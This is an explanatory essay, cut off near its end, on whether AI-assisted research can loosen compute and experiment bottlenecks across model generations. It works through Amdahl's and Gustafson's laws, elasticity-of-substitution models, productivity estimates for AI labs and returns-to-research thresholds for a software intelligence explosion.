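# Can faster AI research loosen its own later bottlenecks through larger gains per model?

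## The argument and where it came from

Companies that build AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write code quickly and in quantity, but they can do much less to speed up an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a month, and they are still weak at judging which ideas deserve such an experiment. The usual view is that these slow steps limit how much faster AI research as a whole can get. The counterargument is that speeding up the other steps can make each new model so much better that the slow steps become less of a bottleneck.

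A bottleneck is a step or input whose limited capacity holds back the whole process. Some people use the word more strictly, to mean an input that every unit of progress uses up in the same amount, so that nothing else can make up for a shortage of it. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between the two senses.

### How a new model is made

A model iteration, or model generation, is one full cycle of research, training and testing that ends in a new model. The leading companies publish little about their iterations, so it helps to look at an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the data, code and intermediate versions.

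The cycle starts with ideas, such as a new mixture of training text or a different way of rewarding good answers. Coming up with ideas and writing the code to implement them take little besides labor, and AI now helps most with the code.

Researchers then test whether the idea works, starting with small models because they take less compute. The small experiments behind Olmo's base model went up to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the largest finished model has 32 billion. But small models are poor guides. On many math and code tests they score no better than chance, and noise hides the difference between a good idea and a bad one. To address this, Ettinger and colleagues used 23,000 scores from 70 existing models to group together tests that rank models alike. They added questions to the noisy tests or dropped those tests. For small models, they replaced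 right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of how well the model predicts the text of a correct answer. This work took mostly labor and made small experiments more informative, which is an early hint that labor can sometimes substitute for compute.

Ideas that survive go on to larger experiments, which use mostly compute, and the best of them go into the main training run, during which people mostly wait. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in this stage, which took nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages on selected text brought the total to about 47 days. Post-training, which teaches the model to reason and follow instructions, took nine more days. The team had to run parts of it several times because nobody has a good theory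 of the right settings. It tried four learning rates side by side for 36 hours, then spent half a day comparing the results. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and the software rewards good answers, took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to unstable machines.

The team tested candidate models after every stage. These tests used a lot of compute because reasoning models write at length before they answer. The work took 56 days, from the start of training to the test of the finished model, and the compute would cost $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Neither figure includes the earlier research in which Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

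At the companies studied so far, final training runs account for a small part of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of it. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These estimates of spending have wide error bars. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so shares of actual computation could be different. Still, experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, is clearly a large cost, and people name it as the bottleneck more often than any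 other input.

### Amdahl's law

The case for a ceiling comes from computer design. In the 1960s many engineers had high hopes for machines with several processors working at once. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, objected that part of every computation has to happen in sequence. Data housekeeping alone made up 40% of the instructions computers executed in ordinary use, and extra processors would not speed it up. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping therefore capped speed at five to seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part improved by nearly as much.

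The paper has no equations. Others later gave the argument the form now known as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose that writing code takes up half the time spent on AI research and that AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 5% of the original total time and the other work still takes 50%, so the whole job takes 55% as long, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2. With the tenfold gain, the other work takes up 91% of the working time, up from 50%. OpenAI described this effect in its own research in September 2026, saying that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

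Nobody disputes the law, which is arithmetic, but people can dispute whether research meets its conditions. One condition is that the amount of work stays fixed. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) gives an example of how this can fail. Two people look for a number in a telephone book, one starting at the front and the other in the middle. Over many searches, they will be twice as fast as one person. On a single search, the second person may be no help, or may find the number on the first line and save nearly all the work. Research is more like this search than like a payroll program, which has a fixed amount of work, because a lucky or well-chosen experiment can make many others unnecessary.

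Amdahl's paper also briefly supports the other side. Amdahl wrote that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome the bottlenecks in a sequential computer, and that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." But engineers had overcome one after another, and Amdahl encouraged readers to trust that they would continue to do so.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

The argument took its present form in April 2026. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published a system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes compute, and the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It estimated that the productivity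 gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress through productivity alone.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied with a post whose title is its main claim: *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Greenblatt did not believe the figure, and complained that nobody outside the company could tell what it measured. He proposed a precise meaning for it, called serial labor acceleration. A company's serial labor acceleration is X if it would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to give it all up and have every employee work X times faster at everything they do, including meetings. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, calls the same thing researcher uplift.

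Several looser measures go by the same name and can give much larger numbers. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This overstates the company's gain, because people give AI many small jobs that they would never have bothered to do by hand. Others are the share of code that AI writes and the growth in code. In one scenario that METR worked out, eight times as much code went with a researcher uplift of only 2.75. Another is the number of extra employees the AI is worth, though Redwood Research points out that having X times as many people is worth much less than having the same people work X times faster.

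Greenblatt's definition has its own weakness, which a reader of the Redwood Research blog noticed. Even very fast people would write less code by hand than ordinary people would with AI, because code would still take them more effort. They would spend their time on other things. The definition therefore compares two companies that do different work, and someone has to judge what each company's mix of work is worth.

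Serial labor acceleration covers only labor. Overall speedup, the factor by which AI progress as a whole goes faster, also depends on computing power and is normally smaller. Greenblatt guessed that a true serial labor acceleration of 4 would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster, and that the real value at Anthropic was nearer 1.55.

### The exchange under the post

Readers then discussed why a large gain for individuals might be a small gain for the company. One commenter argued that averages are the wrong measure. If four kinds of work at a laboratory can handle 10, 12, 20 and 30 ideas a week, the laboratory handles 10. If AI quadruples the capacity of the slowest step to 40, the laboratory handles only 12, because the next slowest step now limits it. Most employees could become more than four times faster in this way while the organization hardly sped up. The commenter thought that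 the same thing happens within a single person's week, and that it biases surveys because people who have just received a new model think of the tasks it has sped up and have not yet noticed the tasks that now take up their time. Another participant accepted the reasoning but doubted that it was the main reason the company's true figure was below four.

A second commenter agreed that this holds for real bottlenecks, meaning inputs needed in the same amount for every unit of progress, but asked how many of the supposed bottlenecks are like that. A company may split its effort equally between two kinds of work only because that split made sense given what each required at the time. When one kind becomes much easier, the company can do far more of it and get by with less of the other. The commenter expected that if algorithms research became a thousand times faster while the supply of chips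 grew no faster than before, AI progress would speed up for at least a while, even if the two had contributed equally in the past.

A third commenter raised the question now under debate in a reply that made two suggestions. The first was that a company would presumably move people and money to whatever had become the critical step, although the commenter wondered whether human organizations can do this at the current pace of AI development. The second was that faster work on the parts that do speed up could bring "bigger gains per model iteration," which might later loosen the remaining bottlenecks.

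### Three ways past a bottleneck

These replies contain three different escape routes, and the evidence that would support one of them may say nothing about the others.

Substitution means using more of the fast input to make up for a shortage of the slow one. Olmo's test suite is a modest example, since careful work on measurement let the team learn more from small models. Substitution takes effect immediately, while a single model is being made. How far it can go depends on how well labor replaces compute, which researchers can try to estimate.

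Reallocation moves resources to the step that is short of them without changing the recipe. This is fairly easy when the step needs labor, because engineers who no longer write much code can spend the time checking results. It is harder when the step needs chips. By Denain and Wu's estimates, if OpenAI had moved its entire 2024 budget for final training runs to the rest of its research, it would have raised the compute there by only about 11% and produced no new models that year. A company can also take chips away from its customers, which reduces revenue, or buy more, which takes time.

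The remaining route, and the main subject of what follows, is that larger gains per model loosen the bottleneck itself. Suppose a laboratory releases two models a year, because training and testing fill most of six months and nobody can shorten them. Faster coding doesn't change that schedule, but it lets staff try more changes and fix more faults in the same six months, so each model improves more on the last. If those improvements include some skill at predicting which experiments will fail, or at writing training software that needs fewer chips, the next generation gets more useful results from the same hardware. Amdahl's law still holds within each generation, but the size of the slow part, which is a fixed input to the law, changes between generations.

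People have done this without AI. The Olmo team changed its algorithm and software for reinforcement learning and made that stage four times faster, so five days of it would previously have taken closer to twenty. The change did not shorten the 47 days of pretraining and the stages around it, which suggests that the route works only if the gain comes at the bottleneck. A model that improves only at coding does not loosen the bottleneck if coding is already fast. Anthropic's own staff listed taste and verification among the weaknesses of Mythos Preview, and those are the skills that would reduce the number of experiments needed.

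Larger gains per iteration also need at least a little substitution to begin with, though perhaps much less than a large speedup from substitution alone would require. In the example, the staff tried more changes with the same experiment compute. If every unit of progress used up a fixed amount of that compute, they could not have done so, the next model would have been no better than it would otherwise have been, and the loop would never have started.

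Skeptics also doubt that the loop would continue if it did start. Their argument predates the April exchange and comes from a debate about whether AI progress could speed itself up through better software alone, without more hardware. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents the skeptical case that researchers would eventually make their experiments as efficient as possible, while new ideas would take more and more experiments to find as the easy ones ran out. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down. On this view, to avoid the slowdown, each generation of models would have to make experiments more productive, and by more than the difficulty of finding new ideas had grown since the last generation.

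## Theory: how far one faster input can carry a single generation

How much AI research gains from one faster input depends on how well that input can make up for the others. Economists study this with a production function, a formula that calculates total output from the quantity of each input. A simple example is a researcher who splits the week between coding and other work, with AI speeding up only the coding.

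### Complements and substitutes

Coding and other work might be strict complements, like left and right shoes. Output would then depend only on whichever is scarcer, which is a bottleneck in the strict sense, and extra code would add nothing to output unless the other work grew with it.

A milder assumption is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is

code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI arrived. If β is a half, four times as much code doubles output, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by ten. Each further gain takes more code than the last, but there is no ceiling.

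The constant-elasticity form, usually shortened to CES, covers both of these cases and everything between them:

output = [β × code^ρ + (1−β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Each quantity here is a multiple of its level before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the best mix of work changes when one kind of work speeds up relative to the rest. If coding becomes 1% faster relative to other work, the best mix contains about σ% more code relative to that work. Strict complements have a σ of 0, Cobb-Douglas has a σ of 1, and inputs with a σ above 1 are good substitutes. Some papers instead report ρ, sometimes written as θ, and a ρ of −1 is equivalent to a σ of 0.5.

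### Moving hours to the slow work

A researcher whose coding gets faster can rearrange the week. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, worked out the best rearrangement and what it is worth. The researcher moves time until the last hour of coding adds as much as the last hour of anything else. If coding is g times faster, this multiplies the ratio of coding hours to other hours by g^(σ−1). Coding hours therefore shrink when σ is below 1, stay the same at 1 and grow above it. Putting the new hours back into the production function gives the uplift U, the factor by which total output rises:

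U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this approaches g^β, the Cobb-Douglas answer. At σ = 0 it becomes

U = 1 / ((1−β) + β/g)

which is Amdahl's law with β in place of f and g in place of s.

So Amdahl's law already accounts for people moving to the slow work when they finish the fast work early. An organization whose people don't move gains less than the law predicts. The laboratory in the April exchange, with steps that could handle 10, 12, 20 and 30 ideas a week, gained only 20% from quadrupling the slowest. If every step has the same number of staff, anyone can do any job, and the laboratory spreads people so that no step holds up another, it handles 15 ideas a week before AI arrives and almost 21 afterward, a gain of 39%. Amdahl's law gives the same figure for a fourfold speedup of the slowest step, which took 37.5% of staff time. Moving people helps less when they cannot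 do each other's jobs. For example, a programmer with no sense of which experiments are promising adds little to the step that chooses them.

Amdahl's figure is also the minimum gain for a researcher who can reallocate their time freely. They can get that much by keeping the old mix of work and finishing it sooner, so they have reason to change the mix only if doing so brings a larger gain.

For any σ below 1, though, the gains eventually run into a ceiling. As g grows without limit, the term that contains it vanishes and leaves

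(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

If coding initially took half the time, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5. There is no ceiling at σ = 1 or above.

These formulas measure the value of the work, which can differ a lot from the time saved. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for a code change, and the engineer, who still spends four hours on each kind of work, now finishes eight code changes. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%, and the new day's work would take twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is between the two, at 41% if the work follows a Cobb-Douglas function. If AI instead makes coding five times faster, the uplift is 67% for the old work and 200% for the new work, and the gain in value is 124%.

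The gap is widest for jobs nobody would have bothered to do by hand, which Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call Cadillac tasks in *Formal Uplift*. One of the two researchers began building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one in minutes instead of months. Even for work that people did before, a huge speedup may be worth little. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours, which seems to double the working day. If such reviews also took five minutes a day before AI, σ is 1 and total output rises by only about 5%.

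Anthropic's code output suggests that σ between coding and other research work is not very low. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that this would be impossible if the two kinds of work were strict complements and coding had taken half of researchers' time. Even with instant coding, researchers could only double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. At a σ of 0.3, producing eight times the code would require coding to be 114 times faster, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa found this implausible and put σ at 0.5 or higher. He acknowledges that the inference is weaker if the new code is wordier than the old or if much of it serves Cadillac tasks.

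The formula also assumes that σ stays the same however fast coding becomes. Cunningham warns against assuming this for large speedups, giving the example of a machine that turns lead into gold. A slightly lower price would hardly change what people make out of gold, but if the price fell by 99%, they might use it in place of steel and bronze, and no single σ describes both responses.

### A fixed stock of chips

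Researchers can move hours between tasks, but they cannot turn spare hours into chips. Now let the two inputs be research labor and experiment compute, and hold compute fixed while labor becomes g times more productive. The CES function gives a speedup of

[β g^ρ + (1−β)]^(1/ρ)

where β is now the weight on labor. The ceiling falls to (1−β)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With equal weights and a σ of 0.5 it is 2, half the ceiling for movable hours. The ratio of the two ceilings is always 1/(1−β), because that is how much more slow work people can do once they have left the fast task completely. Here are the results when β is a half:

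| σ | Movable hours, 10x speedup | Movable hours, ceiling | Fixed chips, 10x speedup | Fixed chips, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 10 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | none | 3.2 | none |

With fixed chips, a tenfold speedup gives similar results at a σ of 0.7 and a σ of 0.9, but the ceilings differ by a factor of a hundred. Results from modest speedups are therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling is. The direct estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) don't settle the question either, because they range from strict complements to substitutes.

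The ceilings are also an argument against low values of σ. If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace of software progress on today's chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* rejects any ceiling below about 10 as implausible, which would put σ above roughly 0.77. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the hopeless ones early. This is a judgment about researchers who don't exist yet, and a skeptic can accept the low ceiling. But because the formula is symmetric, the skeptic must also accept that, at a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited chips would only double the pace with today's staff.

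### Greenblatt's formula

Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold serial labor acceleration would make AI progress 1.75 times faster comes from a Cobb-Douglas function. In the appendix to the Redwood Research post, the speed of AI research is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labor is the serial labor acceleration and compute is experiment compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Greenblatt offers this as a rough guide for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and leaves aside the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

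With four times the labor and the same compute, research goes 4^0.55 times faster, or about 2.14. That is the speed of algorithmic progress, however, and Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from using more compute in training runs, which continues at its old pace. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76

which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and this takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3. Kwa starts from the same formula and puts the requirement for doubling at about 3.5, but that figure doubles only algorithmic progress and leaves out the contribution of larger training runs.

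The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, and over that range a fourfold labor acceleration speeds up overall progress by between 1.3 and 2.1 times. Anthropic's requirement for doubling progress is much higher, at about ten times the reported fourfold gain. If the gain means serial labor acceleration, this requirement implies a labor exponent of about 0.25, a little below Greenblatt's range.

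The choice of Cobb-Douglas matters even more for large accelerations. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that labor and compute keep weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Without more chips, even unlimited labor would then make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress at most 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress without more chips is possible only if σ is above about 0.53.

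### Research as many tasks

These calculations treat AI as speeding up existing labor. AI can also take over tasks that people used to do, and *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models both effects. Jones divides research into a very large number of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. "Machines" here includes microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment as well as AI. A CES function combines the results of the tasks. A laboratory splits a fixed budget between people and machines, at given prices, to make the fastest progress.

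Money in this model moves between tasks as hours did in the researcher's week, so the ceiling has the same form:

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

where s is the share of research spending that goes to machines. Labor gets about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other developed countries, which makes s one-third. For most examples Jones uses a σ of 0.5, close to what an earlier study found for the median scientific field. If machines became infinitely good at everything they do now, progress would then speed up by (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and the telescopes and centrifuges stayed as they were, the speedup would be 1.44.

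Jones supports a low σ with an example from economics. For one large statistical regression, a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take a lifetime to invert by hand, but progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much. Amdahl's law, another of Jones's examples, fits less well. Jones assigns it a σ of 0.5 because a system's overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. But when a laboratory can move its spending, as in this model, Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0, and the ceiling is only 1.5.

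Very capable AI is worth far more when it takes over work that people do now. If it took over a quarter of human tasks and did them infinitely well, the ceiling would rise from 2.25 to 4. If it took over 90%, the ceiling would be 225. To speed up research tenfold, AI has to take over at least about half of human tasks, however good it is. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about 100 times more productive than they are now to reach that speedup, and if it takes over 80%, about 10 times. But if machines are barely more cost-effective than people, handing them every remaining task adds nothing to the pace of progress.

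Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter," with millions of copies of an AI working much faster than people. In Jones's model, with a σ of 0.5, even these AIs would speed up research less than tenfold if more than half of the tasks people do now still required people.

Jones expects large differences between fields. Extremely capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but it might do little for drug development, where experiments take up much of the work. AI research shares features of both, since its product is software but much of its budget goes to experiments. Suppose experiments take half the budget and AI becomes infinitely good at everything else. At a σ of 0.5, Jones's formula gives a ceiling of 4, which the company could reach only by spending everything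 it saved elsewhere on more chips at the current price. If no more chips are available, the formula for a fixed stock applies and the ceiling is 2.

### What a single generation leaves out

All of these ceilings apply to a given share of slow tasks, value of σ and usefulness of each chip, but the better model that comes out of the research may change these.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers a laboratory where AI can do a share α of research tasks and only people can do the rest. However much AI labor it has, the laboratory can do at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as much research as its people could do alone. At a σ of 0.5, this ceiling is 4 when AI can do half the tasks, 16 when it can do three-quarters and 100 when it can do 90%. An AI model that can do more tasks than its predecessor therefore raises the ceiling for the research that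 produces its successor. To get close to that ceiling, the laboratory also needs more AI labor, because otherwise it spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the analysis, so the result applies to bottlenecks in human work, not to a shortage of chips for experiments.

Researchers use chips to run experiments, so a fixed stock of chips can become less limiting as algorithms improve. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If those experiments are as informative as before, then with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4 without any new chips.

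A constraint can also tighten from one generation to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model depends on two algorithms and AI helps improve only one. If the total compute is the sum of what each algorithm uses, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls, because the other algorithm soon accounts for almost all of the compute.

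## Theory: when larger gains widen the constraint for the next generation

### Shorter cycles or larger gains

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory spends four months on research for each model and then two months training it. AI makes the research ten times faster but doesn't speed up training. If the laboratory does as much research per model as before, the research takes 0.4 months and each model takes 2.4 months in total instead of six, so new models arrive 2.5 times as often. Even if research were instant, training would still take two months, so the pace would only triple, as Amdahl's law predicts.

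The laboratory could instead keep the six-month cycle and put ten times as much research into each model. The gain per iteration, measured in doublings of software efficiency, then grows by a factor of 10^λ, where λ measures diminishing returns. If λ is 1, ten times the research gives ten times the gain, and if λ is 0, the extra research adds nothing. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, keeping the six-month cycle gives faster progress if λ is above about 0.4.

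Schedules in between are possible too. With t months of research, the gain grows as t^λ and the cycle lasts t + 2 months. Progress per month is fastest when

t = 2λ/(1−λ)

The speed of research does not appear in this formula, so if four months was the best choice before AI arrived, which implies a λ of two-thirds, it is still the best choice afterward. The laboratory releases as many models as before, but each improves on the last by 4.6 times as much. An unchanged release schedule is therefore poor evidence that research has not sped up.

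The example leaves out some reasons to prefer short cycles. A better model can help with research only once it exists, and a company with rivals may not want to wait. The example also assumes that experiments run ten times faster along with everything else. If AI speeds up only the labor and the chips are fully in use, the laboratory gains less on either schedule.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

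Computer engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) described results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. In three physics and engineering simulations, between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential. By Amdahl's law, the speedup should have been about 110 to 200, but the machine achieved 1,016 to 1,021.

It did so because people rarely use a faster machine to finish the same problem sooner. They give it a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. At Sandia the parallel part of the work grew with the number of processors, while loading the program and other sequential steps took no longer than they used to. Suppose that sequential steps take up a share s′ of the running time on a machine with N processors. A single processor would then need

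s′ + (1−s′)N

times as long for the same job. This is Gustafson's law, and it has no ceiling as N grows.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* did not refute the older law, however. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two formulas measure the sequential share differently. If ten processors spend 60% of their running time on sequential steps, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6, while Amdahl's gives 1.6 for the same 60%. But Amdahl's law uses the share of time a single processor would spend on those steps, which is only 13% here, and with 13% it also gives 4.6. Larger problems have a higher speedup limit because sequential steps make up a smaller share of the work.

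The laboratory's training time also shrinks as a share of the work. Training takes two months, which is a third of the time needed to make an old model. A model with ten times the research would have taken 42 months to make at the old speed, and training would have been less than 5% of that.

This depends on the sequential part not growing with the problem, or growing too slowly to matter, as HPCwire notes. That condition is much less certain for AI research, because better models may need larger experiments.

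### Cheaper experiments, larger experiments

Let A stand for software efficiency, with a value of 1 today. As A rises, a given experiment takes less compute, and its cost falls by a factor of A^γ. But better models can also make old experiments uninformative. Suppose that the smallest experiment still worth running grows as A^φ, measured by the compute it would take with today's software. A fixed stock of chips can then run

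A^(γ−φ)

times as many informative experiments as it can today.

Suppose efficiency rises 16-fold. If γ is 1 and φ is 0.5, any given experiment needs a sixteenth of the compute it did before, but experiments have to be four times as large, so the same chips can run four times as many and the constraint loosens. If γ and φ are both 1, the savings and the growth cancel out, and the laboratory runs as many experiments as before, however good its models become. If γ is 0.5 and φ is 1, it can run only a quarter as many, so the gain in efficiency tightens the constraint.

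The value of γ depends on where the efficiency comes from. A better training algorithm usually reduces the compute needed to train test models too, which suggests a γ near 1. A trick that lets the finished model run on less compute doesn't help experiments on pretraining, but it does help with reinforcement learning, where models spend much of their time writing answers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, raises the more pessimistic possibility in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that progress elsewhere in software may not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need, in which case γ is close to 0.

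*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes both possibilities for φ. If better algorithms let people train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. But once the best model is the size of some future GPT-12, experiments on the scale of GPT-3 may not reveal much, and researchers may have to train something like a GPT-10 instead.

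Perhaps a useful experiment always needs a fixed share of the main training run's compute, say a hundredth. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed training time, the main run uses the same compute in every generation, so the experiment does too. This is the case where γ equals φ. The constraint loosens only if experiments shrink relative to the models they are meant to improve.

The evidence is mixed on whether small-scale results hold at large scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI quotes one of the people who trained GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether training with more compute also requires more compute for experiments.

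AI can also change φ directly. A model that is good at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones lets researchers run smaller experiments, even if it doesn't reduce the resources any particular experiment needs. A model with better research judgment may make each experiment more useful without changing the number of experiments.

### Returns to research

Even with more experiments, progress slows down if improvements get harder to find faster than research effort grows.

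Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing even though the workforce grows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In the model, efficiency then becomes infinite after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would intervene.

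The dividing line between the fizzle and the explosion above is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At the dividing line r is 1, while it is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

A formula that economists commonly use for technological progress leads to the same result:

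growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^d

Here E is research effort, λ measures diminishing returns to effort as before, and d measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/d. If AI does all the research and only labor matters, doubling efficiency A doubles the effort that a fixed stock of chips can provide. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−d), so it rises over time only if r is above 1.

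The model can also include experiment compute, using Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. If labor grows in proportion to A while the number of experiments stays fixed, effort grows only as A^0.55, so progress accelerates if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

If γ−φ is 0.5, the same chips also run A^0.5 times as many experiments. Effort then grows as A^(0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5) = A^0.775, and the threshold for r falls to about 1.3. If γ−φ is 1, the threshold falls to 1, the value it would have if research needed no chips. If γ−φ is −0.5, the threshold rises to 3.1. A laboratory with an r of 1.5 would therefore gradually slow down if its chips always ran the same number of informative experiments, but would keep speeding up if that number grew with the square root of efficiency.

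These thresholds assume a σ of 1 between labor and compute. With any σ below 1, the scarcer input eventually determines how fast research effort grows. If the number of experiments never grows, progress eventually slows, whatever r is. If the number grows as A^0.5, effort eventually grows at that rate too, and progress can keep accelerating if r is above 2. So the poorer a substitute labor is for compute, the more the outcome depends on whether experiments come to need less compute.

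Applying the lower thresholds to an r estimated from historical data can count the same benefit twice. If past gains in software efficiency reduced the compute that experiments needed, the historical r already includes that benefit and should be compared with 1.8, not 1.3. Larger gains per model justify a lower threshold for a historical r only if they reduce the compute per experiment faster, relative to software progress, than past gains did.

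### Whether published values already include compute

Published estimates of r use different definitions of research effort, so no single threshold applies to all of them. Epoch AI leaves out compute and measures effort in four fields by the number of people publishing research. Its central estimates of r are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and each of the four estimates depends on a single average rate of software progress.

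Leaving compute out tends to make r too high, because progress that came from more chips gets counted as the researchers' work. The right threshold for these estimates would be 1.8 if compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, and it is higher if compute grew faster, as it probably did in AI.

Epoch AI's best data is for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, where r is about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Effort here is the number of tests run on proposed changes, so it measures experiments more than labor, and on fixed chips it could grow only if each test used less compute. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the source of these figures, also warns that the simpler method of dividing output growth by input growth probably overstates the returns in chess by a lot.

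Other estimates include compute as an input from the start. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* combines growth in laboratories' staff and compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute, and puts r at a little under 1. When compute stops growing, only the remaining third of the inputs can respond to better AI, so the effective value of r is about 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues likewise count researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. They then multiply the return by how much a better model adds to research effort and by how much improved algorithms add to the model. The loop accelerates only if the product exceeds 1, so a low value for any of the three can stop the acceleration. In their calibration, that requires a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many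 tests of AI, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on what companies report about their engineers, and think it has been rising.

All of these estimates also depend on how fast software improves, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the rate at about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Some estimates of r assume only threefold, so they would be too low if the tenfold figure is right. But the newsletter also argues that much of the measured progress came from methods that work better as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress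 would run out.

### Forethought's model of software progress

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most detailed use of r. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the moment when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast. In the paper's model, chips stay fixed from then on and AI labor grows in proportion to software.

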